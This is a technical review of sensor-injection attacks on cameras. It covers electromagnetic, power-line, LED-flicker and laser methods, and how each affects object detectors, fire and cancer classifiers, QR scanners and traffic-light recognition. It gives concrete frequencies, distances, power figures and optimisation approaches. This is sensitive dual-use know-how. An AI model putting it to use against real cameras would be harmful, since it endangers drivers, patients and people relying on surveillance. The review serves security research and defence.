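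Longer exposures made the attack less effective, which Köhler and colleagues attribute to stronger contrast between the bars and the background. The effect of gain is less clear, because they write that higher gain also weakened the attack, yet their 1% result came at the highest gain in this test. A barcode reader relies on the edges of thin bars, so the result does not show that equally faint noise would hide a car from an object detector.

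### Shape and brightness

*GhostShot* aimed to produce visible pictures in normal light. In their slides, Ren and colleagues describe the changes produced by the earlier method as unnoticeable in such light.

Their method depends on aliasing, the effect that makes a wheel in a film seem to stand still when it turns a whole number of times between frames. In the imaginary camera, a 60 MHz wave completes exactly three cycles from one pixel to the next. The ADC always samples it at the same point in its cycle, so every pixel gets the same offset:

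offset = V·sin φ

V is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and φ is its phase, the point in the cycle at which the ADC samples it. A phase of 90° adds V to every reading, and −90° subtracts it. The attacker draws a shape by varying V as the camera reads the pixels, and reverses the phase wherever the pattern should be darker than the scene.

The frequency must be almost exact to produce a clean picture. At 60.001 MHz, the offset rises and falls 1,000 times a second, or 20 times per frame, which covers the picture with horizontal light and dark stripes. At 60.04 MHz, it rises and falls twice in every row, so the stripes are vertical. Such stripes can be enough to hide an object, and Ren and colleagues used them for that purpose.

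Ren and colleagues showed that an attacker can darken pixels as well as brighten them. They wrote dark letters with an average brightness of 120 on a background of 181. When they varied the background from black to nearly white, they could add up to 127 levels on black and subtract up to 123 at a background level of 250. Köhler and colleagues had written that an attacker can only brighten pixels, but they did much of their work in darkness, where a black pixel cannot get any darker, so those tests could hardly have shown darkening.

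### How a false pattern gets its colour

To produce a coloured pattern, the offset must change sign from one pixel to the next. In the imaginary camera, a 70 MHz wave does this because it completes 3.5 cycles between pixels. Along a green-and-red row, every red reading rises and every green one falls, or the reverse if the attacker flips the phase. The same happens to blue and green in the other rows. The attacker sets the colour by choosing the strength and phase separately for each kind of row.

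As with errors that alternate between rows, demosaicing turns these into an even tint. Suppose the signal adds a to the red readings and subtracts a from the green ones in the same rows, while it adds b to the blue readings and subtracts b from the green ones beside them. Over a large area, bilinear demosaicing gives an average error of a in red, −(a + b)/2 in green and b in blue. A grey surface with a value of 100 in each channel changes as follows, before white balance:

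| a | b | Red, green, blue | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −40 | 140, 100, 60 | Orange |
| −40 | 40 | 60, 100, 140 | Blue |
| 40 | 40 | 140, 60, 140 | Purple |
| −40 | −40 | 60, 140, 60 | Green |

Ren and colleagues produced orange, blue and purple letters by this method, as well as a rainbow with seven colours.

These errors cancel in the brightness signal, (R + 2G + B)/4, so in this simple model the attacker can choose the hue but not the brightness. That fits Ren and colleagues' statement that they control a plane of colours rather than the full three-dimensional range. In a black scene, the readings that should fall are already at zero, so the errors no longer cancel. The orange pattern becomes (40, 20, 0), which is brighter than its surroundings. This clipping helps the attacker at night, when a false object can appear as coloured light.

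White balance, colour correction and the tone curve change the colours again. To compensate, Ren and colleagues adjusted the picture before transmission, using trials on a camera of the same model. They could produce any hue, but the colours came out strongly saturated. Paler colours would require controlling each pixel separately, and their equipment was too slow to do that. Black-and-white and coloured patterns also need different frequencies, so a single carrier wave cannot produce both at once.

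### Tests on 15 cameras

Ren and colleagues tested nine analogue CCTV cameras and six digital cameras, all in their original metal cases and with default settings. They injected coloured patterns into all 15 cameras and black-and-white patterns into ten. The other five were all digital, and the team found no suitable frequency for injecting black-and-white patterns into them within the range they searched. The analogue cameras were also easier to disturb. The largest increase in brightness ranged from 114 to 156 levels out of 255 across the analogue models, and from 41 to 103 across the digital ones.

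The effect was strongest with the antenna next to the camera and weakened steadily up to 60 centimetres, the longest distance in the main test. With a directional antenna, the team produced the effect from up to 1 metre away. The hue barely changed with distance or angle, probably because a weaker signal reduces a and b by the same proportion.

Under the standard formula for radio transmission, doubling the distance requires four times the power, and Ren and colleagues' measurements roughly agreed. Increasing the range from 7 centimetres to 7 metres would then require 10,000 times the power. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to antennas that are far apart, and the tests took place within a fraction of the 6-metre wavelength of a 50 MHz signal.

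The attacker in *GhostShot* needs more preparation than the one in the barcode test. Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the camera's model, resolution and frame rate, and perhaps has a similar camera to practise on. To put a pattern in a chosen place, the attacker must also receive the target's radio emissions. Likewise, Jiang and colleagues write in their survey that an electromagnetic attacker needs exact knowledge of a device's timing to force it into a chosen state, but may need only an approximate frequency to disrupt it.

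### False cars, fires, tumours and QR codes

For the computer-vision tests, Ren and colleagues placed one of the CCTV cameras in front of an LCD monitor that displayed the scenes, with the antenna 7 centimetres away. The object-detection test simulated night vision. They injected a car or a person into 60 dark backgrounds and ran three detectors: YOLOv4, YOLOv7 and Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object. They counted an injection as successful if the detector reported the false object with a confidence above 0.5.

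| Detector | False cars detected | False people detected |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 98.3% | 100% |
| YOLOv7 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 100% |

These errors all make the detector report objects that are not there. Dark backgrounds suit the attack because they leave the most room to brighten pixels and contain little detail that could show through a false car. Ren and colleagues gave no detector results for daylight scenes and did not measure whether stripes would make these detectors miss real cars.

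They measured both kinds of error for fire detection. They took 100 pictures with fire and 100 without from each of two image collections, NASA 2018 and D-Fire. They injected flames into the pictures without fire and hid the real flames in the others with stripes. Two programs then classified the results. The medical test had the same design, using a program called DSMIL to detect cancer in 100 image patches of cancerous tissue and 100 of healthy tissue from Camelyon16, a collection of microscope slides.

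| Program and images | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, NASA 2018 | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.91 → 0.09 | 0.63 → 0.08 |
| FireNet, NASA 2018 | 0.77 → 0.18 | 0.94 → 0.11 | 0.58 → 0.09 |
| YOLOv5, D-Fire | 0.83 → 0.21 | 0.96 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.11 |
| FireNet, D-Fire | 0.80 → 0.17 | 0.93 → 0.05 | 0.65 → 0.04 |
| DSMIL, Camelyon16 | 0.66 → 0.40 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 0.59 → 0.33 |

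These scores imply that YOLOv5 normally missed 32 of the 100 fires in the D-Fire images and raised about 3 false alarms. Under attack, it missed 89 fires and raised nearly 70 false alarms. Its accuracy under attack, 0.21, was far below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss because the attacker pushed each picture towards the wrong answer.

DSMIL was a weak classifier even without interference, missing 41 of the 100 cancerous patches. With interference, it missed 67, and its false alarms rose from about 28 to about 55. Ren and colleagues also injected a cancer pattern into the pictures from two real microscopes viewing a kidney tissue sample. This showed that the equipment was vulnerable, but they did not report how often a diagnosis would change.

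In the QR code test, the team injected codes for a short text, a picture and a script, and more than ten scanning systems all decoded the intended content. The injected codes had to be clear enough for scanners to read their squares, whereas the noise in Köhler and colleagues' barcode test only had to stop a real code from scanning.

People were not much better at spotting the falsified images. Ren and colleagues asked 40 participants to judge real and falsified images of six kinds, and the participants averaged 58% accuracy. They missed 55% of the falsified traffic images and 85% of the falsified cell images. The team had matched each pattern to its background and placed it carefully, so less careful attacks would probably be easier to notice.

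Zhang and colleagues also list *MagShadow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) among studies that manipulate pixel values with electromagnetic signals. *MagShadow* is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer.

### What this means for vehicles and surveillance

Most vehicle and surveillance cameras now use CMOS sensors, and nobody in these studies managed to inject a picture into one. Köhler and colleagues repeated their frequency search at 3 centimetres on two CMOS cameras, a Logitech webcam and an Axis surveillance camera. The webcam's SSIM dropped at a few frequencies, but further attempts at those frequencies failed, and the team attributed the drops to a fault in the webcam's connection to the computer. Ren and colleagues also observed no comparable effect in CMOS cameras.

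The difference in readout may explain the negative results on CMOS sensors. A CMOS sensor amplifies the signal inside each pixel, and many designs then digitize a whole row at once, so a band is much easier to produce than the outline of a car. Zhang and colleagues describe the effects as row-based on CMOS sensors and as aimed at individual pixels on CCDs. CMOS cameras are still vulnerable to other forms of injection, including one that changes the colours in the image, so the negative results apply only to this kind of drawing.

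The CCD results have some direct relevance to surveillance. Nine of the 15 cameras in *GhostShot* were CCTV models, and Köhler and colleagues note that analogue CCD sensors are still common in older CCTV systems and cheap drones. A fixed camera also gives an attacker time to hide a transmitter nearby and tune it. However, a transmitter at 7 centimetres would practically have to be attached to the camera, and someone who can get that close could also cover the lens. Unlike covering the lens, injection can add a believable false object without touching the camera or leaving a trace.

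We can infer much less about cars from these results. The sensors differ, and Jiang and colleagues point out that moving targets are harder to reach with a coherent signal. A false car in the image would also have to grow and shift convincingly as the real car moved. Ren and colleagues kept patterns stable over consecutive frames and animated them, but they measured detection rates with a stationary camera in front of a monitor.

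## Rainbow-coloured bands in a CMOS camera

The researchers who drew pictures into CCD images could not do the same with CMOS cameras. In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a cruder effect that works on a CMOS sensor. A carefully tuned radio signal covers the picture with translucent bands of red, green and blue. With these bands, four small object detectors missed 16 to 21 more of every 100 objects than without them.

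The camera was an OV5647, a common five-megapixel sensor, connected by a ribbon cable to a Raspberry Pi computer. It faced a 4K screen showing street scenes. A 3-watt amplifier drove the antenna, which stood about 5 centimetres from the cable.

### Bands that follow the signal's modulation

The team used an amplitude-modulated signal, a fast carrier wave whose strength rises and falls at a much lower frequency, called the modulation frequency. They searched carrier frequencies from 20 to 160 MHz and modulation frequencies up to 50 kHz. The rainbow-coloured bands appeared repeatably with the carrier at one precise frequency near 85 MHz and the modulation frequency between 26.16 and 46.16 kHz.

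The bands were close together at a modulation frequency of 26.16 kHz, and their spacing increased with frequency until they were far apart at 46.16 kHz. They tinted the street scene but did not cover it.

Zhang and colleagues, who presented the work at an IEEE signal-processing workshop in November 2025, could adjust the spacing of the bands. They did not show that they could put a chosen colour in a chosen place, as Ren and colleagues had done with CCD cameras, so their description of the effect as control over pixel colours is generous.

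### Where the signal entered

Most earlier attacks on CMOS cameras produced purple strips, which depend on lost data packets. Zhang and colleagues report that the rainbow bands changed the colours of pixels without any packet loss. They conclude that the signal "highly likely" acted on the pixels directly, and leave the physical cause to future work.

The look of the bands supports part of this argument. An offset added to the readings preserves the scene's contrast, so a car still shows through the tint, whereas a missing row removes part of the scene. The OV5647 sends 10-bit readings, from 0 to 1,023, so an error on the cable that flips the highest bit changes a reading by 512. Scattered errors of that size would produce bright or dark specks, not a smooth tint.

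The evidence suggests that the interference enters the analogue part of the sensor, but it does not show that it enters at the pixels specifically. The signal travels from the photodiode to the ADC through an amplifier inside the pixel and a wire shared by the whole column, and the ADC also needs a reference voltage. A disturbance at any of these points would occur before the transmitter computes its checksum, so it would also cause no packet loss. Elsewhere in the paper, the team more cautiously places the interference in the analogue processing before digitisation.

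The signal may also have arrived through the power supply, because the ribbon cable carries the sensor's power as well as its data. *CamPI* describes how signals injected into a camera's power supply produce stripes in its pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not measure voltages inside the sensor, so they could not tell these routes apart.

A later experiment with the same sensor model shows that radio signals can change its raw readings even when no light reaches it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues covered the sensor with opaque material and examined the raw values before any image processing. Interference raised the highest reading in each image from an average of 50.5 to 679.8. The median reading rose only from 16.1 to 18.3, so a few pixels accounted for the most extreme changes. The visible effects were noisy dots and coloured strips from lost rows, not rainbow bands. Flipped bits on the cable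 could also produce isolated high readings, so the experiment shows that the data was corrupt before it reached the ISP, but not that the corruption began in an analogue circuit.

The closest parallel to the rainbow bands comes from a different sensor, the Sony IMX378, a CMOS sensor common in smartphones. In *RF-Eye-D*, Zhuang, Long and Fu (2025) used plain waves of around 100 kHz to inject faint stripes into its pictures, as a way to mark photographs taken secretly where photography is forbidden. Reducing the power made the stripes fainter until people could no longer see them, as one would expect from an added voltage. By contrast, Zhuang and colleagues describe the purple strips from transmission errors as always strong. Varying the power would also be a useful test of the rainbow bands, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues plan to do this.

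### Could the bands be a beat with the row rate?

Zhuang and colleagues explain their stripes as aliasing, the effect behind the CCD patterns. In the IMX378 it acts on whole rows, because each column has its own ADC and all of them sample a row at the same moment. The stripes are wide if the wave completes almost a whole number of cycles between rows. Close to a multiple of the sampling rate, the number of stripes is

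stripes = rows × (signal frequency − nearest multiple of the sampling rate) / sampling rate

The measured sampling rate was 93.0848 kHz and the row count was 3,036, so a signal 307 Hz above a multiple of the sampling rate should give 10 stripes.

As they raised the frequency, the number of stripes fell to a minimum and rose again at regular intervals. At one minimum, 116.356 kHz, blue and orange areas filled the picture, the two tints that an error produces when it reverses from one row to the next. The match is imperfect because, at the sampling rate they measured, a 116.356 kHz wave advances by one and a quarter cycles per sample, whereas an exact reversal would need a half cycle left over.

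The same kind of beat might explain the rainbow bands. No one has tested this, and the calculation below is an inference from the sensor's published clock settings. Zhang and colleagues do not state which mode their sensor was in, but its Linux driver, the software that configures it, lists the possibilities. Dividing the pixel rate by the number of clock ticks per row gives the row rate. It also depends on the driver's version, because Stevenson (2025), in *Use the same PLL config for full, 1080p, and binned modes*, raised the pixel rate in two modes from about 81.7 to 87.5 MHz. (A PLL is a circuit that generates a clock signal, and a binned mode combines neighbouring pixels to make a smaller picture.)

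| Sensor mode | Row rate | Cycles per row at 26.16 kHz | Cycles per row at 46.16 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 30.77 kHz | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| 1080p, older setting | 33.80 kHz | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| 1080p, newer setting | 36.22 kHz | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| Binned, older setting | 43.07 kHz | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Binned, newer setting | 46.15 kHz | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The full-resolution mode best fits the two ends of the frequency range. At 46.16 kHz the modulation completes almost exactly 1.5 cycles per row, so the error reverses from each row to the next and demosaicing turns it into broad areas of colour. The frequency is about 10 Hz from an exact match, so the tint would go through about two thirds of a colour cycle in the 63 milliseconds it takes to read all 1,944 rows. At 26.16 kHz the error would repeat every 6.7 rows, making about 290 fine stripes. Consistent with these estimates, the team saw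 sparse bands at the higher frequency and dense ones at the lower.

The binned mode with the newer setting also has a near-exact match at 46.16 kHz, but at one cycle per row, so neighbouring rows would receive almost the same error. The picture would become slightly brighter or darker, with little change in colour except what white balance adds.

Even in the full-resolution mode, the simple beat does not explain some observations. Near 30.77 kHz the modulation completes one cycle per row, so the bands should become wide there and narrow again at higher frequencies. Zhang and colleagues describe a steady trend, but their two example pictures show only the ends of the range. Two thirds of a colour cycle would also make only one or two broad bands at 46.16 kHz, and they do not report how many bands appeared.

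An error that reverses from row to row produces orange and blue bands but no green ones. The green bands may come from the slight non-linearity of amplifiers. A circuit with a small squared term in its output responds to an amplitude-modulated signal at both the modulation frequency and twice that frequency. The modulation completes 1.5 cycles per row, so the doubled frequency completes 3, which gives every row nearly the same error. Where this second error lowers the readings, white balance makes the picture greenish.

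The carrier could produce a beat of its own if it reached the ADCs directly, which would help to explain why it had to be set so precisely. The published settings are not accurate enough to check this, because a clock error of 20 parts per million corresponds to 1.7 kHz at 85 MHz.

An experimenter could test the row-rate explanation by keeping the signal constant and switching the sensor's mode. At 46.16 kHz, the broad coloured bands in the full-resolution mode should become a nearly colourless change in brightness in the newer binned mode. If the bands stayed the same, the row rate would not be the cause.

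### What the detectors missed

For the detection test, Zhang and colleagues recorded 93 street scenes from the screen, with and without interference. They labelled the people, cars, motorcycles, buses, trucks and traffic lights by hand and ran six detectors: four versions of YOLO, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. Each cell below gives the score without interference, then the score with it.

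| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 0.753 → 0.628 | 0.719 → 0.513 | 0.775 → 0.632 | 0.606 → 0.470 |
| YOLO11n | 0.784 → 0.678 | 0.709 → 0.550 | 0.774 → 0.647 | 0.618 → 0.509 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.745 → 0.667 | 0.774 → 0.607 | 0.820 → 0.672 | 0.651 → 0.521 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.736 → 0.810 | 0.750 → 0.555 | 0.797 → 0.684 | 0.698 → 0.540 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.501 → 0.492 | 0.742 → 0.735 | 0.832 → 0.793 | 0.608 → 0.544 |
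| DETR | 0.307 → 0.284 | 0.745 → 0.702 | 0.724 → 0.657 | 0.430 → 0.377 |

Both mAP scores fell for all six detectors. YOLOv5nu lost the most recall, finding about 72 of every 100 real objects without the bands and about 51 with them. Faster R-CNN found about 74 in both conditions.

Precision and recall together also give a rough number of false boxes. If a detector finds 75 of 100 objects with a precision of 0.736, it reports about 102 boxes (75/0.736), of which about 27 are false. This calculation pools all classes, so it is only approximate if the team averaged the scores class by class.

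| Detector | False boxes per 100 real objects |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 24 → 30 |
| YOLO11n | 20 → 26 |
| YOLOv10n | 26 → 30 |
| YOLOv8n | 27 → 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74 → 76 |
| DETR | 168 → 177 |

YOLOv8n's precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, rose even as it missed more objects, because it lost about a quarter of its correct boxes but half of its false ones. The bands may have lowered its confidence scores across the board. If the cut-off is 0.5 and every score falls by 0.1, all boxes that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 disappear, and false boxes are more likely than correct ones to have such low scores. Alternatively, the cut-off itself may have changed. Some evaluation software chooses the best cut-off separately for each set of images, and the paper does not state how the team set it. Either way, a car's computer that relied on YOLOv8n would get fewer false alarms but miss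 more cars.

The score cut-off may also help explain why Faster R-CNN and DETR lost little recall. Both produced many false boxes even without interference, which suggests that the team kept boxes with low scores. If the bands lower a car's score from 0.6 to 0.3, the car is lost at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.2. Average precision is less sensitive to the cut-off. On mAP@0.5, Faster R-CNN lost 0.039 and DETR 0.067, while the YOLO models lost between 0.113 and 0.148, so the two larger detectors do seem to have been less affected by the bands.

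It is unclear whether their design was the reason, because the detectors also differ in size. The "n" in the YOLO names stands for nano, the smallest version of each model, and this Faster R-CNN is many times larger. The paper also does not give the number of labelled objects or any margin of error. In a set of 1,000 objects, the fall in Faster R-CNN's recall from 0.742 to 0.735 would be seven objects, which could easily be chance.

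Faster R-CNN still found nearly all the same objects, but its boxes became less exact. Its mAP@0.5 fell by 5%, while its mAP@0.5:0.95, which depends more on how closely the boxes fit, fell by 11%. Some boxes were probably slightly misplaced or the wrong size. False edges at the borders of the bands might cause this, though the team did not examine the boxes for it.

Zhang and colleagues did not count hiding, creating and altering errors separately. Their example picture shows a hiding error, in which a detector no longer reports a car. The totals suggest that hiding errors were the most common for the YOLO models. YOLOv5nu missed about 21 more objects per 100 but reported only 7 more false boxes. Giving an object the wrong class adds both a miss and a false box, so these two numbers would have been closer if most of the errors had been of that kind. The team also warns that a car might brake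 for a pedestrian who isn't there, but their figures do not show how often the bands made a detector report a nonexistent person.

Filming a screen may also have affected the scores. Zhuang and colleagues found it harder to recover their marks from photographs of computer screens than from those of rooms or documents. They suggest that one reason is moiré, the false pattern that appears when a screen's grid overlaps with a sensor's. Zhang and colleagues used the screen in both conditions, so moiré alone cannot account for the drop. But it could make objects harder to recognise and leave them closer to the cut-off before the bands appear, so the size of the drop might be different in a real street.

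### What happened inside the ISP

The paper's abstract states that the artifacts propagate through the image signal processing pipeline and cause wrong predictions. The experiment supports this for the pipeline as a whole, because the bands were still visible in the finished pictures and the detectors performed worse on those pictures. The team compared only finished pictures, so the experiment does not show how each stage affected the bands. Noise reduction may have weakened them, for example, or sharpening may have strengthened their edges.

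Demosaicing and white balance must have affected the colour of the bands, but the same band in the final image could come from a small error that the ISP amplified or from a larger one that it partly removed.

Raw files would settle much of this. Later work by Zhang, Yang and colleagues shows that a Raspberry Pi can record raw values from the same sensor model. Researchers could save a raw file and a finished picture from the same exposure, measure the error in each row before processing, then repeat the processing with one stage changed at a time. They could also keep exposure and white balance fixed, to rule out the possibility that the bands lowered the scores by changing the camera's automatic settings. Such a change would also alter how the street looks between the bands, and some of the missed objects might be there.

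## Stripes from the camera's power supply and from flickering light

Because a camera reads its pixels in order, a disturbed power supply, a flickering lamp or a pulsed laser can put stripes in its pictures. Stripes from the power supply get their colour differently from stripes caused by light, because light passes through the Bayer filter before it becomes charge, while a supply disturbance enters the circuits behind the filter.

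### Where a stripe gets its colour

A supply disturbance that adds 10 to every raw reading in a wide stripe would turn a grey surface there slightly pink, as in the earlier worked example.

Light raises the red, green and blue readings by different amounts, even before the camera processes them. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a CMOS sensor whose green pixels turn about 60% of green photons (550 nanometres) into electrons, while its red and blue pixels turn less than 10%. A green flash of 50 units would add about 30 to the green readings and at most 5 to the others. The table applies this to the same grey surface, with raw readings of (50, 100, 62.5) and gains of 2, 1 and 1.6. Its figures for the red laser are invented.

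| Cause of the stripe | Raw red, green, blue | After white balance | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply disturbance, +10 | 60, 110, 72.5 | 120, 110, 116 | Slightly pink |
| Supply disturbance, −10 | 40, 90, 52.5 | 80, 90, 84 | Slightly green |
| Scene lighting 10% brighter | 55, 110, 68.75 | 110, 110, 110 | Grey |
| Green laser | 55, 130, 67.5 | 110, 130, 108 | Green |
| Red laser | 80, 103, 64.5 | 160, 103, 103 | Red |

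A flickering lamp of the same colour as the other lighting leaves the surface grey, because it multiplies all three readings by the same factor. Added light can only raise the readings, whereas a voltage can also lower them. A strong enough laser saturates all three colours and turns the stripe white.

Demosaicing adds less false colour to light stripes because the exposure time blurs their edges. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, calculate the height of a stripe as roughly

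rows = (pulse length + exposure time) / time between rows

One of their surveillance cameras started a new row about every 18.5 microseconds. With an exposure of 200 microseconds, the edge of a light pulse spreads over about 11 rows, so neighbouring rows differ by only about a tenth of the stripe's full strength. A disturbance in the power supply acts during readout and can reverse from one row to the next, and demosaicing turns that reversal into a strong tint. An experimenter could tell the two causes apart by lengthening the exposure, which makes stripes caused by light taller but should not change the height of stripes that arise during readout.

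Automatic white balance can also change colours outside the stripe. Yan and colleagues photographed this effect when a laser stripe across part of the picture made the camera set the wrong gains for the rest. They considered using it to change a traffic light's colour in the image without the stripe covering the light, but expected the change to be weak.

### From the power cable to a pattern

*CamPI*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, deals with image classification, where a network gives the whole picture one label. The attacker has access to the camera's power cable and adds a fast oscillation to the supply. According to *CamPI*, the oscillation reaches the sensor's readout circuits and produces stripes by aliasing, as in Ren and colleagues' attacks on CCD cameras. The injected frequency again sets the direction and spacing of the stripes.

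The attacker can also draw a pattern by varying the oscillation's strength in time with the readout, as on CCD cameras. The picture then shows both the pattern and the stripes caused by the oscillation.

The *CamPI* supplement reports that the method produced stripes in all six cameras tested, four CMOS and two CCD. The CMOS result is surprising because earlier attempts to draw pictures electrically had worked only on CCD cameras. Slanted or vertical stripes require pixels to pass through a circuit one at a time, whereas many CMOS sensors sample a whole row at once.

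The type of camera may explain this. The main physical test used a Hikvision surveillance camera. *PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and describes it as an analogue high-definition camera, which sends its picture to a recorder as a varying voltage. That voltage carries the pixels in sequence, even if the sensor does not read them out that way. A disturbance on this output would enter after the ISP, so demosaicing and white balance would not colour it. *CamPI* places the interference earlier, at the sensor's readout. A recording of the raw mosaic could show which explanation is right.

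### How *CamPI* chooses the signal

Testing every candidate signal on a real camera would be slow, so *CamPI* simulates them. The simulation calculates when the camera transmits each pixel and the value of the aliased wave at that moment. It then crops and resizes the pattern, copies it into the red, green and blue channels, adds it to a finished picture and limits the result to between 0 and 255.

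The simulated stripes are therefore grey, whereas demosaicing and white balance would tint a real disturbance that entered before those steps. The simulation still predicted the physical results well, so either the real stripes had little colour or their colour had little effect on the classifiers.

An optimisation program adjusts the signal's frequency, strength and phase until the classifier produces a different label. The white-box version uses the network's internals to calculate which small adjustment helps most. The black-box version uses only the network's outputs, keeping and recombining the signals that work best. Both versions also test each signal on shifted, rotated and brightened copies of the picture, so that the signal's effect does not depend on one exact view.

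In simulation, *CamPI* tested seven classifiers on 1,000 pictures and counted an attack as successful if the predicted label changed. The white-box version succeeded on 96.8% of pictures on average, ranging from 90.6% (ResNeXt-101) to 99.8% (VGG-19). A simpler one-step search averaged 49.8%, so choosing the stripes carefully accounted for much of the effect. When the program put more weight on keeping the change small, the white-box average fell to 79.1%.

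The physical test used 100 pictures and the Hikvision camera:

| Attacker's knowledge | Success in simulation | Success with the real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Network's internals | 98% | 92% |
| Network's outputs only | 85% | 82% |

These rates measure how often the label changed, not how serious the mistake was. The classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, some close in meaning, and calling an analogue clock a wall clock counts as a successful attack. *CamPI* did not test object detectors.

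### Power wiring and object detection

*PowerRadio* does include object detection. Its attacker reaches the camera through the ground wire that links a building's sockets. The signal raises and lowers the voltages of the ground and supply wires together, so the voltage between them stays the same and an ordinary voltage regulator does not remove the signal. The ground wire then acts as an antenna beside the camera's video wire.

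Jiang and colleagues filmed a person entering a room with eight surveillance cameras, some of them CCD models, and ran the object detector YOLOv8 and the face-recognition program Facenet on the footage. YOLOv8 failed in every frame from six cameras, 93.1% of frames from a Sony and 75.5% from a Panasonic. Facenet's failure rate ranged from 59.7% on the Panasonic to 99.0%. For one camera, the team also varied the length of wire between the attacker and the camera from half a metre to 15 metres, and Facenet still failed in 97% or 98% of frames.

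In these errors, the detector missed one person in a room. The test does not show how often stripes would make a detector report a person who isn't there or confuse a car with a truck.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the Panasonic's better result to its digital noise reduction, which made deep stripes harder to produce. They also write that the signal interferes with the analogue video that the camera transmits. Noise reduction inside the camera cannot weaken interference that enters after that step, so either at least some of the interference in the Panasonic entered earlier, or the camera resisted the stripes for another reason.

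### Flickering lamps and image classification

The first well-known studies of light stripes appeared around 2021. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) lit objects with red, green and blue LEDs that flickered too fast for people to notice. A phone camera with a rolling shutter recorded coloured stripes on the objects, which the classifier ResNet-101 then mislabelled.

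They modelled each pixel as

I = I_amb + I_sig·g(y)

I_amb is the pixel's value under the ordinary lighting, I_sig is the extra value it would have with the LEDs fully on, and g(y) is the average strength of the LED signal while row y was exposed. I_sig depends on the object's colour and brightness, so a black surface shows almost no stripe. A voltage added in the readout would appear on black and white surfaces alike.

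The team also had to account for the ISP. They undid the tone curve before adding the light and reapplied it afterwards. A red LED also raised the green and blue values, and the phone made proprietary colour corrections, so they optimised the flicker over a range of measured colour changes instead of relying on one exact model.

Sayles and colleagues chose target labels that the classifier already tended to confuse with the object. In simulation, their success rate ranged from 35% for making a rifle look like binoculars to 99% for making a coffee mug look like perfume. With a real mug photographed from different angles, the classifier labelled the mug as perfume in 84% of pictures at an exposure of 1/2000 second and 72% at 1/750 second. Without the flicker, it labelled the mug correctly every time.

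The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. The phone read a row every 10 microseconds, so an exposure of 1/250 second averages the flicker over the time needed to read 400 rows, compared with 50 rows at 1/2000 second. Bright surroundings also weakened the attack, and the team expected it to be most useful indoors or in low light.

Later work used flickering lamps outdoors to make a network misread traffic signs, first in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) and then in a follow-up by Guo, Wu and colleagues, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (2025). This is also a classification task, but it is harder than the mug test because an approaching sign covers different rows in each frame, so the stripes drift across it unless the flicker is synchronized with the camera.

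### Laser stripes and object detection

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues pointed a pulsed laser at the camera instead of lighting an object. This produced stripes in all seven CMOS cameras they tried, but not in a CCD camera that exposed all its pixels at once.

They simulated the effect on detectors by recording the stripes from a surveillance camera in a dark enclosure and laying them over frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, which gave about 7 million altered frames. They compared the boxes that two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the faster but less accurate SSD, produced with and without the stripes. An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box with an IoU above 0.5.

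With an exposure of 200 microseconds and the longest pulses, up to 90% of objects disappeared from SSD's detections and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN's. Elsewhere, Köhler and colleagues give 75% as the maximum for SSD. Longer pulses hid more objects but barely changed the number of misplaced or newly appearing ones. These counts omit altering errors, because a car whose box stayed in place but whose label changed to "truck" would not count as hidden, misplaced or new.

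Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few tall ones, even though the laser was on for the same total time. The paper attributes this to the fine detail that the stripes add, which especially affects small objects. Blurred edges may also have contributed. At the longer exposure, one long pulse per frame lights about 41% of the rows at least partly, while the same laser time split into 30 short pulses lights 55%.

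The overlays may exaggerate the effect in bright scenes. Suppose a laser adds 0.1 to a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tone curve raises values to the power 1/2.2. In the finished picture, a black pixel then rises by 0.35, but a pixel that started at 0.5 rises by only 0.06. If the team added a stripe recorded in the dark to a finished frame, both pixels would rise by 0.35. The team did not model automatic exposure or focus, which they acknowledge could change how the stripes look.

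### Laser stripes and traffic lights

A car's software has to find a traffic light before it can classify its colour, so *Rolling Colors* involves both detection and classification. Yan and colleagues placed a red or green laser stripe over the light in the picture. A detector's confidence hardly changed when the stripe covered the whole light but fell considerably when the stripe cut across the light's outline, so they made the stripe taller than the light.

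They first simulated the attack on 248 red and 250 green traffic lights from driving pictures, using the recognition software of the Apollo self-driving platform. With the best laser settings for each picture, the software recognized 18.2% of the red lights as green and 34.4% of the green lights as red.

They then aimed real lasers at five cameras facing a half-size traffic light. They tested Apollo and a network written for a competition by the dashcam company Nexar. These are averages over the five cameras:

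| Software | Red read as green | Red light missed | Green read as red | Green light missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.3% | 32.7% | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Nexar network | 20.8% | 48.0% | 65.9% | 32.7% |

Both programs missed a red light more often than they classified it as green. Yan and colleagues consider a missed light less dangerous, because a car can slow down if its map shows that a light should be there. The results varied widely between cameras. On the most vulnerable camera, a model the researchers believe Tesla uses, 30% of red lights were classified as green and 86% of green lights as red.

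On a moving car, the result depended on how steadily the laser reached the lens. With the laser mounted inside the car, the colour changed over several consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials. When a researcher aimed the laser by hand from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres away, a red light became green in 16 of 38 trials and a green light became red in 9 of 50. The car drove at no more than 20 kilometres an hour.

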